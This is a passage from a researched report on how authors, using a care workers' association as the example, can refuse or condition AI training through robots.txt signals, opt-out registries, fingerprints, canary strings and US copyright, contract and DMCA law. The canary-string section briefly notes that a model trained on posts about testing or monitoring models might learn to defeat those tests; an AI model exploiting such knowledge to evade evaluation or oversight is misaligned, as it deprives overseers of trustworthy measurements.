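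Cooper, who directs the Knight-Georgetown Institute, thinks the signal may become the standard in practice whatever the IETF decides, because the largest search and AI companies have agreed to read it. She regrets that they did not add a matching signal for search, which would have let a site allow search and refuse AI training in one place.

### Which conditions fit

| Signal | Refusal | Use limit | Values demand |
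|---|---|---|---|
| Google-Extended | Yes, for Google's Gemini models | No | No |
| TDMRep | Yes | Only in a linked policy | Only in a linked policy |
| Content Signals | Yes | No | No |
| RSL | Yes | Only in linked terms, apart from broad kinds of user | Only in linked terms |
| CC signals | Yes, with exceptions | No | No |
| IETF drafts | Yes, for generative models | No | No |
| Shared signal | Yes, for generative models | No | No |

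None of these vocabularies has a term for covert monitoring or for a yearly review of how a model treats care ethics. CC signals come closest in spirit to a values demand, because an author can use them to request something in return, but the options are credit, support or openness, and none of these gives the author a say in the model's behaviour. TDMRep and RSL can link to a document containing the care workers' clause. A machine can follow the link, but a person still has to read the clause and decide whether the company can meet it.

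The IETF notation does have room for more. A site can attach extra parameters to an answer, and Keller and Thomson foresee later standards that add conditions to preferences. For now, however, their draft requires software to ignore any parameter it does not know. Suppose the association invented one for its use limit:

```
Content-Usage: train-ai=y;not-for=covert-monitoring
```

Software that follows the draft would drop everything after the semicolon and record that the association permits training on its essays without any limit. If the association instead wrote `train-ai=n` with an exception attached, the same software would record an unconditional refusal. Creative Commons' design uses this safer order, and an author with a use limit should do the same by refusing in the signal and offering permission in the licence.

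Keller and Thomson's draft allows for such an offer. They write that a legal agreement explicitly permitting a use will probably apply despite a machine-readable refusal. They seem to have had private deals in mind, but a public licence that grants permission on stated terms could plausibly work the same way.

### The association's file

The association could publish this robots.txt file:

```
# No AI training without a licence.
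# See "AI licence" on this site for the terms.

User-agent: __usage_ai-training
Disallow: /

User-agent: Applebot-Extended
User-agent: Bytespider
User-agent: CCBot
User-agent: ClaudeBot
User-agent: Google-Extended
User-agent: GPTBot
User-agent: meta-externalagent
Disallow: /

User-agent: *
Allow: /
Content-Signal: search=yes, ai-train=no
Content-Usage: train-ai=n

License: ADDRESS-OF-LICENCE-FILE
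```

The first group is the shared signal. The crawler names in the second group come from the file Cloudflare generates for customers who want to block AI training. They are still necessary because the shared signal is not yet in force everywhere, and because Meta, Apple and Common Crawl have not pledged to honour it. The third group allows all other crawlers, including search engines, but refuses training in two notations in case a crawler understands either. The last line gives the address of an RSL file, which can prohibit training in RSL's own terms and link to the clause that allows it under certain conditions.

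The price is that Gemini will not answer from the essays, because the rule for Google-Extended covers grounding too.

For a flat refusal, the association would delete the comments about a licence and the last line. The rest would stay the same, as it would for the values demand. A crawler therefore cannot distinguish an association that would welcome a careful developer from one that wants nothing to do with AI. A developer who might have accepted the use limit has to notice the comment or the link, read the clause and get in touch, which is much more work than leaving out 2,000 essays.

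### How many sites use these signals

*Consent in Crisis* (Longpre et al., 2024) tracked how websites' rules changed as AI companies began to collect text on a large scale. It audited 14,000 web domains that supply common training datasets, including C4, a cleaned-up set of pages from Common Crawl. In the year from 2023 to 2024, robots.txt restrictions came to cover about 5 percent of all the text in C4 and at least 28 percent of the text from its most important and actively maintained sources. Restrictions in terms of service covered 45 percent of C4.

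For a large part of the dataset, a site's terms restricted crawling while its robots.txt file allowed it. Some of this is probably neglect, since a lawyer tends to write the terms and a technician the file. But terms of service can also contain conditions that robots.txt cannot express, such as permission for research but not for commercial use. Sites with such conditions had to block too much or too little.

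Cloudflare later found that only 37 percent of the 10,000 most popular domains on its network had a robots.txt file. Of those files, 7.8 percent blocked GPTBot, 5.6 percent blocked Google-Extended, and less than 5 percent blocked each of the other well-known AI crawlers. About 3 percent of all the domains therefore blocked GPTBot. Longpre and colleagues measured amounts of text instead and found the strictest rules at the sources that mattered most for training, so the two results are compatible. Cloudflare took the gap between GPTBot and the other crawlers as a sign that some sites wanted to refuse training but had named only the best-known crawler. The shared signal could help those sites, but only if they learn about it and update their files.

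### Copies at other addresses

Every signal in robots.txt applies to a web address, not to the text itself. If a nursing forum reposts one of the essays, the forum's file governs that copy, and the forum may have no file or may welcome AI training. Under Keller and Thomson's rules for combining preferences, a refusal overrides a permission when a developer receives both for the same text. But a developer who finds the essay on the forum receives only the forum's preference and has no reason to look for the association's.

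The signal is also controlled by whoever runs the server, often someone other than the author. Keller and Thomson warn that a preference in robots.txt shows only that it came from a server. A care worker who publishes her essay on a blogging platform usually cannot edit the platform's robots.txt file, so she depends on the settings the company has chosen for all its users.

Even on the association's own site, a rule in robots.txt stops covering the essays if a redesign moves them to a new path. TheDropTimes found a similar gap in Drupal, a widely used system for running websites. Drupal can store a licence for each article or photograph but does not automatically turn those records into the shared signal. Under Illyes and Thomson's draft, a new preference also applies to an essay only after a crawler has fetched the updated robots.txt file and then fetched the essay again.

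Illyes and Thomson mention two ways around the problem. An author can embed the preference in the work itself, so that copies include it, or record it in a registry that developers can search by work instead of by address. They do not specify either method, and they point out that plain text, the form in which most essays enter a training dataset, has no standard place to embed anything.

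## Marking the work itself: opt-out registries, fingerprints and canary strings

An opt-out registry is a list in which authors record works or web addresses they want left out of AI training. A developer compares its dataset with the list before training, so the list can cover copies on other people's websites and text that a crawler collected long ago. Spawning's *Reflections on the Hamburg Court's Ruling on LAION* points out that developers sometimes download a dataset months or years after it was collected, and that changing robots.txt after collection has no effect on the dataset.

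### Spawning's registry

Mat Dryhurst and the musician Holly Herndon founded Spawning in 2022. Its website Have I Been Trained let artists search LAION-5B, a list of links to more than five billion captioned images that helped train Stable Diffusion. Artists could add their own images to the Do Not Train registry, which developers could query automatically.

Open Future's *Spawning.ai announces to have collected opt-out requests for 80 million artworks* (2023) reports that artists had entered about 40,000 of the works, or one in 2,000, through the website. The rest came through platforms such as ArtStation and large owners such as Shutterstock.

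VentureBeat's *Stability AI to honor artist opt-out requests for Stable Diffusion 3* reported that Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, had promised to honour these requests. According to Spawning's *In the EU, Opt-outs Are the Way Forward*, Stability AI removed the registered images from the training data of Stable Diffusion 3 and Stable Cascade. Spawning also named Hugging Face as a partner and expected other large developers to follow.

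Open Future's *Stakeholder's consultation and call for expression of interest* (2026), a reply to a European Commission survey, describes the registry as apparently unmaintained and no longer open to the public. (The reply mentions "several million entries", far fewer than 80 million, perhaps because it counts them differently.) The search site may have outlived the registry, since a catalogue entry, *Spawning Do Not Train Registry*, lists a new feature there in September 2025. But a developer that starts training today can't look up the artists' refusals.

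### Opt-outs run by developers

BigCode, a research project of Hugging Face and the software company ServiceNow, ran its own opt-out for The Stack, a dataset of source code from GitHub. Programmers could enter their GitHub usernames in a tool called "Am I in The Stack" to see which of their projects the dataset contained, then file a removal request through GitHub. Their GitHub accounts also served as evidence that the code was theirs.

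Before training its StarCoder2 models, BigCode accepted opt-out requests until 20 November 2023, then removed 1,561 projects belonging to 91 users and organisations. That is a tiny number for a dataset of this size, but we can't tell from it which of the other programmers were happy to share and which had never heard of the opt-out tool. To deal with old copies, BigCode required anyone who downloaded The Stack to agree to move to newer versions as it removed more code.

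These measures do not change a model that has already been trained. Newton-Rex (2024), a composer who once led Stability AI's audio team, argues in *The insurmountable problems with generative AI opt-outs* that no opt-out scheme has ever required a developer to retrain its existing models from scratch. He adds that nobody can recall weights once a developer has published them. Developers may also train new models on the output of old ones, so a work can keep contributing to them after its author opts out.

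OpenAI announced a more ambitious tool, Media Manager, in May 2024. Authors and artists would tell OpenAI which works they owned and whether it could train on them, and OpenAI would recognise those works wherever they appeared. OpenAI aimed to have the tool ready by 2025 but did not deliver it. It would have had to determine who owned each work and which other files were copies of it, two problems that BigCode could mostly avoid.

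### Who may enter a work

A registry that accepts entries from anyone lets people opt out work that isn't theirs. In July 2026 the European Commission published a study of a possible EU registry. Pinsent Masons' *AI opt-out registry for content creators backed in new study* reports that this registry would not "adjudicate ownership".

CommonsDB, a European registry of openly usable works, operates without a judge to settle conflicting claims. Open Future's *CommonsDB Feasibility Study* explains that the system verifies the identity of each organisation that supplies records and links every digitally signed record to its supplier. When two records conflict, the system alerts the suppliers so that they can correct them. The identity checks and signatures establish who made a claim, but a verified supplier can still be wrong.

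For AI training, wrongly recording a permission is worse than wrongly recording a refusal, because it exposes an author's work to a use she never allowed, while a false refusal deprives a developer of one text. A registry could therefore accept refusals after a light check and require better proof from anyone who grants permission.

### Matching an entry to a copy

The simplest opt-out registry lists web addresses. It can exclude a whole website but, like robots.txt, it misses copies, excerpts, paraphrases and translations on other sites unless someone enters those addresses too.

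An exact hash is a short code that a program computes from a file's contents to identify the file. Identical files produce the same code, but any change to a file produces a different one, so extracting an essay's text from its web page breaks the match.

A similarity fingerprint still matches after small changes to the text. The main candidate is the International Standard Content Code (ISCC), an international standard since 2024. For text, its content fingerprint ignores spaces, punctuation and capitals, takes every run of 13 letters, and condenses the runs into 64 bits. Texts with more runs in common have more matching bits. If J is the number of distinct runs that appear in both texts divided by the number that appear in at least one, each bit matches with probability (1 + J)/2, so the expected number of differing bits is 32 × (1 − J).

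One of the care workers' 1,500-word essays has about 7,000 letters, which gives these rough figures:

| Copy of the essay | J | Differing bits out of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| One word changed | 0.995 | 0.2 |
| Whole essay followed by 1,500 words of comments | 0.5 | 16 |
| One word in ten changed | 0.47 | 17 |
| Excerpt of 150 words | 0.1 | 29 |
| Thorough paraphrase or translation | about 0 | 32 |

Two unrelated texts also differ in about 32 bits, give or take four, so a developer can't use the fingerprint to tell the excerpt from an unrelated essay. If a developer accepted matches with up to 16 differing bits, chance alone would link each essay to about 370,000 of the 9.7 billion documents in Olmo 3's web data. A limit of five bits would make chance matches rare, but it would usually miss the essay with comments. Longer fingerprints reduce chance matches, and a registry could fingerprint each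 paragraph separately to catch excerpts, though it would then need many more entries.

Kluwer Copyright Blog's *TDM registry* praises fingerprints for surviving changes of format and minor edits, while Newton-Rex objects that content recognition misses modified copies and screenshots of text. Both are right, but about different kinds of copies. The ISCC software also offers a code for similarity of meaning, which might catch a paraphrase or translation but could also match two nurses' independent essays on calming a frightened patient.

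TDM·AI, a protocol from the company Liccium, attaches an opt-out to a work's ISCC fingerprint. Open Future considers the design strong because the fingerprint is computed from the content, so nobody can strip it out, but in January 2026 it found no public deployment of the protocol. *Technical TDM Opt Out Solutions*, from the German digital industry association Bitkom, concludes that none of the seven opt-out systems it examined has achieved significant adoption.

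### Plans for a European registry

The registry in the Commission's study would use the ISCC alongside existing signals. An author would compute a fingerprint, create a record and declare the opt-out, either through a form or in bulk. A developer would compute fingerprints for its data and check them against the records. The author could later update the record, and the change would apply to every matching copy, as Kluwer Copyright Blog notes. *EU study backs copyright registry pilot for AI training opt-outs* (Preiss, 2026) reports that the study recommends starting with a pilot. A central search tool would connect to industry or national bodies that handle registrations.

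Registration would have to remain optional because the Berne Convention, the main international copyright treaty, bars countries from making foreign authors' protection depend on formalities. The European Commission's *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution* (2026) accordingly describes the registry as a "complementary means" of opting out.

The European Parliament's *Copyright and generative artificial intelligence* (2026) suggests that the EU Intellectual Property Office (EUIPO), which registers trade marks and designs, might manage and list opt-outs. Kluwer Copyright Blog's *The EUIPO's Metadata Mapping Study* describes EUIPO's own plan, CopyrightView, which would connect existing copyright databases without building a central one. CopyrightView could help developers comply with opt-outs, but it is still at the planning stage. The European Commission has yet to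 choose its next steps and will take EUIPO's work into account, according to the Hellenic Copyright Organization's notice *New study on the establishment of an EU-level text and data mining registry*.

Creative Commons' *Key Issues* (2026) called in October for a common standard and an EU registry. STM, the academic publishers' trade association, objects in *EU Commission publishes feasibility study on TDM right reservation registry* that a registry would be expensive to build and maintain and would not settle whether AI companies comply. A registry would at least make it harder for a developer to claim that it could not find an opt-out.

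### Canary strings

A canary string is a unique sequence of characters that an author puts in a text so that developers can find the text and filter it out of their training data. BIG-bench, a large collection of tests for language models, includes one in its files with a warning that benchmark data should never appear in training data, because a model that has seen the answers gets a misleadingly high score. Some writers on AI safety add a canary to posts about testing or monitoring models, because a model trained on such a post might learn how to defeat the test.

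The filter is easy to build. It searches each document for the string and drops any document that contains it. Anthropic reported doing this with the canaries of known benchmarks when it prepared training data for Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025. Yet OpenAI acknowledged in its 2023 technical report on GPT-4 that parts of BIG-bench had entered the training data by mistake. Users later got a base version of GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet to reproduce BIG-bench's string. This does not prove that the developers trained on the tests themselves, because a model could have learned the string from a web page discussing it, though a complete filter would have removed that page too.

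Unlike a fingerprint, a canary string lets a filter catch a short excerpt or a translation, as long as the string is included. The filter misses a copy if someone leaves the string out or a program discards the part of the page where it appears. The care workers would do better to put the string in the middle of each essay than in the footer.

They would also need a string that developers already look for. If the association invented its own, no filter would recognise it. If it borrowed BIG-bench's, a filter might drop the essays, but the accompanying warning would falsely describe them as benchmark data. A shared canary for authors who refuse training would solve this, provided developers agreed to search for it. (Authors can also use hidden text to prove that training took place, which is a separate purpose.)

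### Who does the work

Newton-Rex's broadest objection to opt-outs is how much work they take. His music and writing have appeared on at least ten websites and services, and he would have to opt out the old works and then every new one, whereas copyright protects them all automatically. He also argues that most people never learn they can opt out. When the music library AudioSparx offered its members an opt-out from a training deal with Stability AI, only 10 percent used it. Yet 95 percent of 4,274 songwriters, composers and publishers polled in Australia and New Zealand said that AI companies must ask permission. These were different groups, and some AudioSparx members may have wanted the deal, so the gap doesn't measure how many missed the chance to opt out.

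In December 2024 the British government consulted on letting developers train on works whose owners had not opted out, and considered a "do not train" registry as one of the tools. Respondents raised the same objection, that opting out would put too heavy a burden on individuals and small firms. Pinsent Masons reports that the government has shelved the proposal.

A central opt-out list saves authors from having to mark many copies in many places, and saves each developer from having to interpret thousands of signals, some of them contradictory. One entry can cover every close copy, and an organisation can register a whole catalogue at once. Organisations supplied nearly all of Spawning's 80 million opt-outs. A nurse who publishes one essay on a blog gains much less unless her blogging platform registers it for her, which it may do without her knowledge.

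*A Thousand Times No* (Rendle, Archer and colleagues, 2025) compares opt-out to YouTube, where material stays available until its owner objects, and opt-in to Spotify, which needs permission first. Newton-Rex wants opt-in for AI training, and no improvement to an opt-out registry would give him that.

### An entry for the essays

A registry entry would suit the care workers' refusal fairly well. Free ISCC software could fingerprint all 2,000 essays in one batch. A developer that checked the registry before training could then identify a clean repost on another site, or last year's copy in Common Crawl's archive. The check would probably miss a Spanish translation or a single paragraph reused in an online nursing course.

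The association could convey the use limit or the values demand by adding a link to its terms, since a record can hold extra information. As in robots.txt, it should refuse training in the entry itself and offer permission only in the linked terms.

The association currently has no suitable registry to join, and Common Crawl has marked the announcement of its opt-out list as obsolete. The association could compute its fingerprints now and publish them on its site, but a developer would have to know they were there.

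## Making a condition binding in the United States

The association could try to enforce its conditions in the United States through copyright, contract, or the law against breaking digital locks. Copyright is the obvious place to start because it applies to everyone, including a developer that never saw the conditions, but it has a large exception.

### Fair use

To sue for infringement, the association must show that it owns the copyright in the essays and that the developer copied them. If the essays are American works, it must also register them with the Copyright Office before it sues. The developer can then argue fair use, and the court weighs four factors:

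1. the purpose of the copying, and especially whether it is "transformative", meaning that it serves a new purpose and does not just replace the original;
2. the nature of the work;
3. how much of it the developer copied;
4. the effect on the market for the work.

If the developer wins on fair use, the licence's ethical terms have no force under copyright.

Two federal judges in San Francisco ruled on the training of large language models in the same week of June 2025. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, three authors sued over books that Anthropic had used to train its Claude models. Judge William Alsup held that the training was fair use because it was highly transformative, and the authors had not alleged that Claude gave users copies of their books. He held that scanning printed books Anthropic had bought was also fair use, but keeping a permanent library of pirated books was not (Techdirt, *Judge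 Alsup*, 2025). The parties have since settled, so no appeals court will review the ruling on training.

In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria also ruled for the developer, but wrote that training on protected works without permission would usually be illegal. He was concerned about market dilution, in which a model trained on books can produce endless competing books and reduce sales of the originals, even if it copies no sentence from them. The thirteen authors who sued had offered almost no evidence that this was happening to them. The law professor Contreras (2026) attributes Meta's win to "poor lawyering" on the authors' side. At the end of July 2026, Contreras listed a scheduled trial on other issues but no early appeal of the fair use ruling.

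The two judges agreed that authors could not count lost training-licence fees as market harm. That reasoning would be circular, because every unlicensed use deprives somebody of a possible fee.

The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit took a different view of licence fees in *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence* on 29 September 2026. Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a legal research service whose editors write headnotes, short summaries of the points of law in court opinions. ROSS, a start-up, wanted to build a rival and first asked for a licence to Westlaw's content, but Thomson Reuters refused (Maynard, Reichman and colleagues, 2025). A contractor then wrote about 25,000 training memos for ROSS, basing their legal questions on thousands of headnotes. Each memo paired a question with passages from court opinions and labelled the passages from "great" to "irrelevant". The finished tool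 answered lawyers' questions with passages from public court opinions and did not display the headnotes.

The trial judge, Bibas (2025), had found the case hard. He revised his 2023 opinion, which had left most of the dispute for trial, and ruled that ROSS had infringed copyright in 2,243 headnotes. According to Jenner & Block's *Court Decides that Use of Copyrighted Works in AI Training Is Not*, the nature of the headnotes and the amount copied favoured ROSS, but the purpose of the copying and its market effect favoured Thomson Reuters and decided the case.

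The appeals court agreed with the result. Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, wrote that this was "no more than an ordinary copyright case", in which ROSS used the headnotes for a very similar purpose and hoped to compete directly with their owner. TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial* (2026) quotes the court as calling the use "minimally transformative at best", since training was only a step towards a rival product. On market harm, Mills (2026), in *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist*, reports that the court counted the developing market for headnotes as training text, even though Thomson Reuters had not shown that it sold such licences to others.

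This is the first appeals ruling on AI training, but ROSS's tool generated no text of its own. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* notes that the court "went out of its way" to say that the case was not about generative AI. Rightsholders still take encouragement from the ruling, and Madigan (2026) makes their case in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, written for the Copyright Alliance, a rightsholders' group. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) argues that the court misapplied the rule that copyright does not protect wording when an idea can be expressed in only a few ways. That objection hardly applies to the care workers' essays, which are personal and could have been written in countless ways.

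The ruling binds federal trial courts only in Delaware, New Jersey, Pennsylvania and the US Virgin Islands. Many AI companies are Delaware corporations, so an author may be able to sue there, though a judge can move the case elsewhere. The author would also need evidence that the AI company's use was taking the market for the text. In April 2026 the same appeals court held that a website was probably making fair use of building standards when it republished them word for word after lawmakers had adopted them as law. Sterne Kessler's *Third Circuit Probes Fair Use in Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence* explains that the standards' owner had failed to prove that the site was taking its market.

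The next large ruling will probably come from New York, where Judge Sidney Stein is handling the combined suits by authors and news publishers against OpenAI and Microsoft. Hendrix (2026), in *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*, reports that the parties asked Stein in September to decide fair use without a trial, and that on 6 November he accepted 56 briefs from outsiders. Market dilution is one of the main disputes. Kang (2026), in *The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation*, explains that Authors Alliance opposes the theory because a rule adopted for AI could later restrict human authors who build on existing works. Stein had not ruled by mid-November.

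ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Map of Copyright Litigation v. AI cos in United States* (2026) counted 138 copyright suits against AI companies at the end of August, and Harfield's *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from November 2026* (2026) counted eight new ones in November. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *AI Trends for 2026 Copyright Litigation* (2026), judges are converging on the view that training a general-purpose model is highly transformative, which favours developers, but they disagree sharply about much else.

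### Does it matter that the developer ignored a condition?

Ignoring a refusal of permission probably does very little to weaken a fair use defense. In *Campbell v. Acuff-Rose* (1994), a case about a rap parody of "Oh, Pretty Woman", the Supreme Court wrote that a refusal does not count against fair use, because a fair use needs no permission. In *Google v. Oracle* (2021), the Court doubted whether a copier's bad faith matters at all. ROSS went ahead after a refusal, but it lost because it was building a competitor. A developer that ignores the care workers' robots.txt file may look bad in court but be no more likely to lose.

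The harm that the use limit is meant to prevent also doesn't count under the fourth factor, because a hidden microphone in a patient's bedroom does not reduce demand for essays about nursing. This use may even help the developer on the first factor, since monitoring patients has nothing in common with the care workers' purpose in writing. After *ROSS*, the company most at risk from a claim by the association is one that uses the essays to build a competing source of care advice, even if it treats patients kindly.

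The association could improve its position by granting real training licences, preferably for money. It could then use the Third Circuit's reasoning to argue that unlicensed training damages a market, although the two California judges rejected that argument. A free licence with ethical terms would support the argument less well, because the association would have no fees to lose. It could cite *Jacobsen v. Katzer*, where the appeals court accepted that a free licence can serve economic interests, but that case concerned licence conditions, not fair use.

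### Breach of a licence condition

If training on the essays is not fair use, a developer needs the licence, and its ethical terms become relevant. The care workers' clause uses "provided that", the words that turned the requirements in *Jacobsen* into conditions. But a later case suggests that those words may not be enough to create a condition.

*MDY v. Blizzard* (2010) concerned Glider, a program that played the online game World of Warcraft while its owner was away. Blizzard, the maker of the game, banned such programs in its terms of use. It argued that players who ran Glider had lost their licence, and so infringed copyright whenever their computers loaded the game into memory. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, rejected this. It held that a licensee infringes only if it exceeds the limits of the licence in a way that involves one of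 the owner's exclusive rights, such as copying or distribution. Running Glider broke Blizzard's rules but did not involve any of those rights. The court worried that otherwise a software company could turn any conduct it disliked into copyright infringement by making the licence depend on it. (It suggested that failure to pay might be an exception.)

An ethical use limit raises much the same concern the court had. A hospital that uses a finished model to listen to patients isn't copying the essays, unless the weights themselves count as a copy. A California judge could therefore treat the ban on covert monitoring as a contractual promise, even though the clause calls it a condition. *Jacobsen* does not remove this risk, because the court that decided it specialises in patents and was applying Ninth Circuit copyright law. The Ninth Circuit's own later decision therefore carries more weight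 in California.

Better drafting could reduce the risk by tying the limit to the moment of copying. The association could add this sentence to its clause:

> This permission covers only copying to train a model that you will supply under terms that forbid covert monitoring.

A developer that copies the essays without intending to impose such terms has no permission to copy them, just as permission to copy for teaching does not cover copying for sale. The sentence would not make a customer's later misuse an infringement by the developer. If the developer intended to impose the terms and did so, but then failed to act against the hospital, the association could sue only for a broken promise.

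The values demand can take a similar form. The association can limit permission to developers that have already signed an agreement about the yearly review. A developer that copies the essays without signing has no licence, but one that signs and later blocks the review may only have broken the agreement.

Open-source programmers have already tried to enforce licence terms against AI training. In November 2022 a group of anonymous programmers sued GitHub, Microsoft and OpenAI in California over Copilot, a coding assistant trained on public code. Many of the licences on that code require anyone who copies it to keep the author's name and the licence text, and the programmers alleged that Copilot reproduced code without either. They claimed that the companies had broken the licences as contracts and had removed copyright information from the code. They did not sue for ordinary copyright infringement,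 to which fair use would have been the obvious defence.

In *Doe v. GitHub*, Judge Jon Tigar let the contract claim over the open-source licences go forward. He dismissed the claim about removed information because the programmers had not shown that Copilot produced identical copies of their code. The programmers appealed that dismissal to the Ninth Circuit, and ChatGPT Is Eating the World still listed the appeal at the end of August 2026. No court in the case has yet decided whether training breaks an open-source licence. Even if the programmers win, the ruling would be about credit, which is much more closely related to copying than the surveillance of patients is.

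### Removing the notice

The claim about removed information comes from section 1202 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) of 1998. It forbids people to intentionally remove "copyright management information" when they know, or have reason to know, that this will help or hide infringement. The statute defines that information to include "terms and conditions for use of the work" as well as the author's name, so the notice under each of the care workers' essays probably qualifies.

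A section 1202 claim is promising for authors whose notices are removed during dataset preparation, but it is difficult to prove. A step that deletes every repeated passage removes notices along with menus and advertisements, so the developer can say that it never intended to remove anyone's terms. Fair use can also defeat the claim. In *Kadrey*, Judge Chhabria rejected the authors' section 1202 claim because he had already found that the training was fair use, so there was no infringement that Meta could have enabled or concealed.

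Judges in New York have disagreed about whether authors can bring this claim. One dismissed a suit by the news site Raw Story against OpenAI because the site had not shown a concrete injury, and Raw Story has appealed. In December 2025, Stein allowed a similar claim by Ziff Davis, the publisher of Mashable and CNET, to proceed. According to Barry Sookman's blog, Stein found the alleged harm close enough to traditional copyright infringement to let the publisher sue. Stein had to assume at that stage that the publisher's allegations were true, so the decision does not establish that OpenAI removed anything unlawfully.

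### Contract

A contract claim does not depend on whether training infringes copyright. The association must show that the developer agreed to the terms, received something in return, and then broke them. Agreement is usually the hardest of these to prove.

When a visitor has to tick a box or press "I agree" before reading, the site can prove that the visitor had notice of the terms and accepted them. American courts generally enforce such agreements. A link to the terms at the foot of a page is much weaker evidence of notice and acceptance. In *Nguyen v. Barnes & Noble* (2014), the Ninth Circuit held that a link on every page did not bind a customer who had no actual knowledge of the terms and had done nothing to accept them.

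A company that keeps taking data after learning the terms may be bound by them. In *Register.com v. Verio* (2004), a New York case, Verio queried Register.com's database of website owners every day for marketing leads, and each answer came with terms that forbade this use. Verio admitted that it knew the terms. The appeals court enforced them because Verio could not keep taking the data while rejecting the conditions on which Register.com offered it. The association could therefore send its terms to the main developers by letter and keep its server logs. A developer whose crawler returned afterwards could no longer claim ignorance of the terms, though it could still argue that it was relying on fair use and had never accepted an offer.

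Reddit is testing this argument against Anthropic in a suit filed in 2025, mainly for breach of its website terms, which prohibit scraping. According to Frankfurt Kurnit's *Is Your Site’s Robots.txt Giving Content to AI Models for Free?*, courts are highly sceptical of terms that nobody signs, particularly in consumer cases, but Reddit may do better against a sophisticated company with actual notice. Reddit also sells access to its data, which makes it harder to argue that Anthropic bypassed the terms by accident. When the firm wrote in early 2026, the court had not yet decided whether Anthropic had assented to the terms. According to Mills, Canadian news publishers sued Anthropic on 19 October 2026, alleging that it broke their sites' terms and bypassed technical protections.

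Whether a scraper was logged in can decide whether it breached a website's terms. In *Meta v. Bright Data* (2024), a California judge held that Facebook's and Instagram's terms did not forbid Bright Data from scraping public pages while logged out, even though it had accounts. The same judge had found in 2022 that hiQ, which collected LinkedIn profiles, had broken the user agreement it had accepted. hiQ had earlier persuaded the Ninth Circuit that scraping public profiles probably did not violate the federal computer-crime law, but that ruling did not release it from its contract.

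These arguments are of little use against a developer that got the essays from Common Crawl. Even if the association has a contract with a visitor to its site, that contract does not bind the developer.

### When copyright law overrides the contract

A claim under a valid contract can still fail because of preemption, the rule that federal law displaces conflicting state law. Contracts are governed by state law, and Section 301 of the Copyright Act bars state claims that protect rights equivalent to copyright, so that states cannot create their own copyright systems.

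Genius, a song lyrics website, encountered this rule when it sued Google for copying its transcriptions. Genius had hidden a pattern of straight and curly apostrophes in the lyrics, and the pattern appeared in Google's search results. Genius did not own the copyright in the songs, so it based its claim on its website terms, which banned commercial copying. The federal appeals court in New York ruled against it in *ML Genius v. Google* (2022), holding that a promise not to copy was too similar to copyright. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2023. Some other courts are more willing to enforce such terms. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), the appeals court in Chicago reasoned that a contract is not equivalent to copyright because it binds only those who agree to it, whereas copyright binds everyone.

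In *X Corp. v. Bright Data* (2024), X, formerly Twitter, relied on terms that prohibited scraping public posts, even though its users owned the copyright in them. Alsup dismissed the complaint, reasoning that X was trying to run a private copyright system in which it could charge for posts that their authors were happy to share and prevent copying that fair use allows. The care workers have a better case than X because they own their essays. But if their website terms forbade all training, a developer could still argue that they were trying to use a contract to override fair use for the entire public.

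An actual agreement between two parties can probably make a condition binding. In *Bowers v. Baystate* (2003), an appeals court enforced a software licence that banned reverse engineering, although fair use might otherwise have allowed it. One of the three judges dissented, partly because the terms came in the packaging and nobody had negotiated them.

Of the three conditions, the refusal is the most vulnerable to preemption because it is a promise not to copy. The use limit adds duties that copyright law does not impose, such as requiring customers to accept a ban on covert monitoring and cutting off those who break it. In *Versata v. Ameriprise* (2014), a Texas court allowed a contract claim over the GPL on similar grounds, because that open-source licence requires people who distribute modified software to share its source code, which copyright law does not. A yearly review of how a model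 treats care ethics is even less like a right to stop copying. The use limit and the review are therefore more likely than the refusal to be enforceable in contract, although they are the hardest to enforce through copyright.

An author without a contract can't easily rely instead on a claim that the developer unfairly profited from the text. Sookman notes that Stein dismissed that claim in Ziff Davis's suit as preempted, following earlier decisions in *Doe v. GitHub* and a case against Stability AI.

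### Robots.txt and digital locks

The DMCA also forbids circumventing a technological measure that "effectively controls access" to a protected work. If robots.txt were such a measure, anyone whose crawler ignored it might break federal law, whether or not the later training was fair use. Ziff Davis made this argument against OpenAI.

Stein rejected the argument on 15 December 2025. Under the statute, a measure controls access if it ordinarily requires a visitor to apply information, or a process or treatment, with the owner's authority, to reach the work. A password does this, but robots.txt is a request that crawlers stay away, and a crawler that never reads the file still receives the page. Stein compared it to a "keep off the grass" sign, which does not control access to a lawn. He also held that ignoring a request is not circumvention.

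Ziff Davis tried to amend its complaint to allege that reputable crawlers obey robots.txt by default, and that OpenAI had reconfigured its crawler to ignore the file after staff found that obeying it hindered their work. Three days after the first ruling, Stein refused the amendment as futile because, even if the allegations were true, the file worked only when a crawler's owner chose to obey it. The same reasoning seems to apply to the shared training signal of October 2026, which uses the same file and does not even include a request that crawlers stay away.

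According to *Are Robots.txt Instructions Legally Binding?* on Eric Goldman's blog, the ruling interprets only this part of the DMCA. A website might still argue that a crawler trespassed on its servers or accessed them without authority, though Goldman expects scrapers to cite the ruling against those claims too. The claims look weak anyway for a small site with public pages, because trespass to a computer generally requires some damage or disruption, and *hiQ* makes the federal computer-crime law hard to apply to public pages. According to Frankfurt Kurnit, a robots.txt file can still help as evidence that a site never gave implied permission and that a scraper knew this.

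Several stronger measures might qualify as access controls:

- A login with a password comes closest to the statute's definition. Yet in *I.M.S. v. Berkshire* (2004), a New York judge held that using someone else's valid password was not circumvention, because the lock had worked as intended.
- A server can refuse requests from named crawlers. If a crawler then gives a false name, the site can say that the crawler evaded a real barrier, but the developer will reply that anyone with an ordinary browser could read the page.
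- A test that distinguishes people from programs requires visitors to complete a process, so it fits the definition better than robots.txt does.

Reddit has tried a version of the last two against SerpApi, a company that collects search results. According to Frankfurt Kurnit, Reddit alleges that SerpApi and others bypassed a search engine's protections to copy snippets of Reddit's content. In this claim, robots.txt serves only as evidence that the scrapers knew they had no permission.

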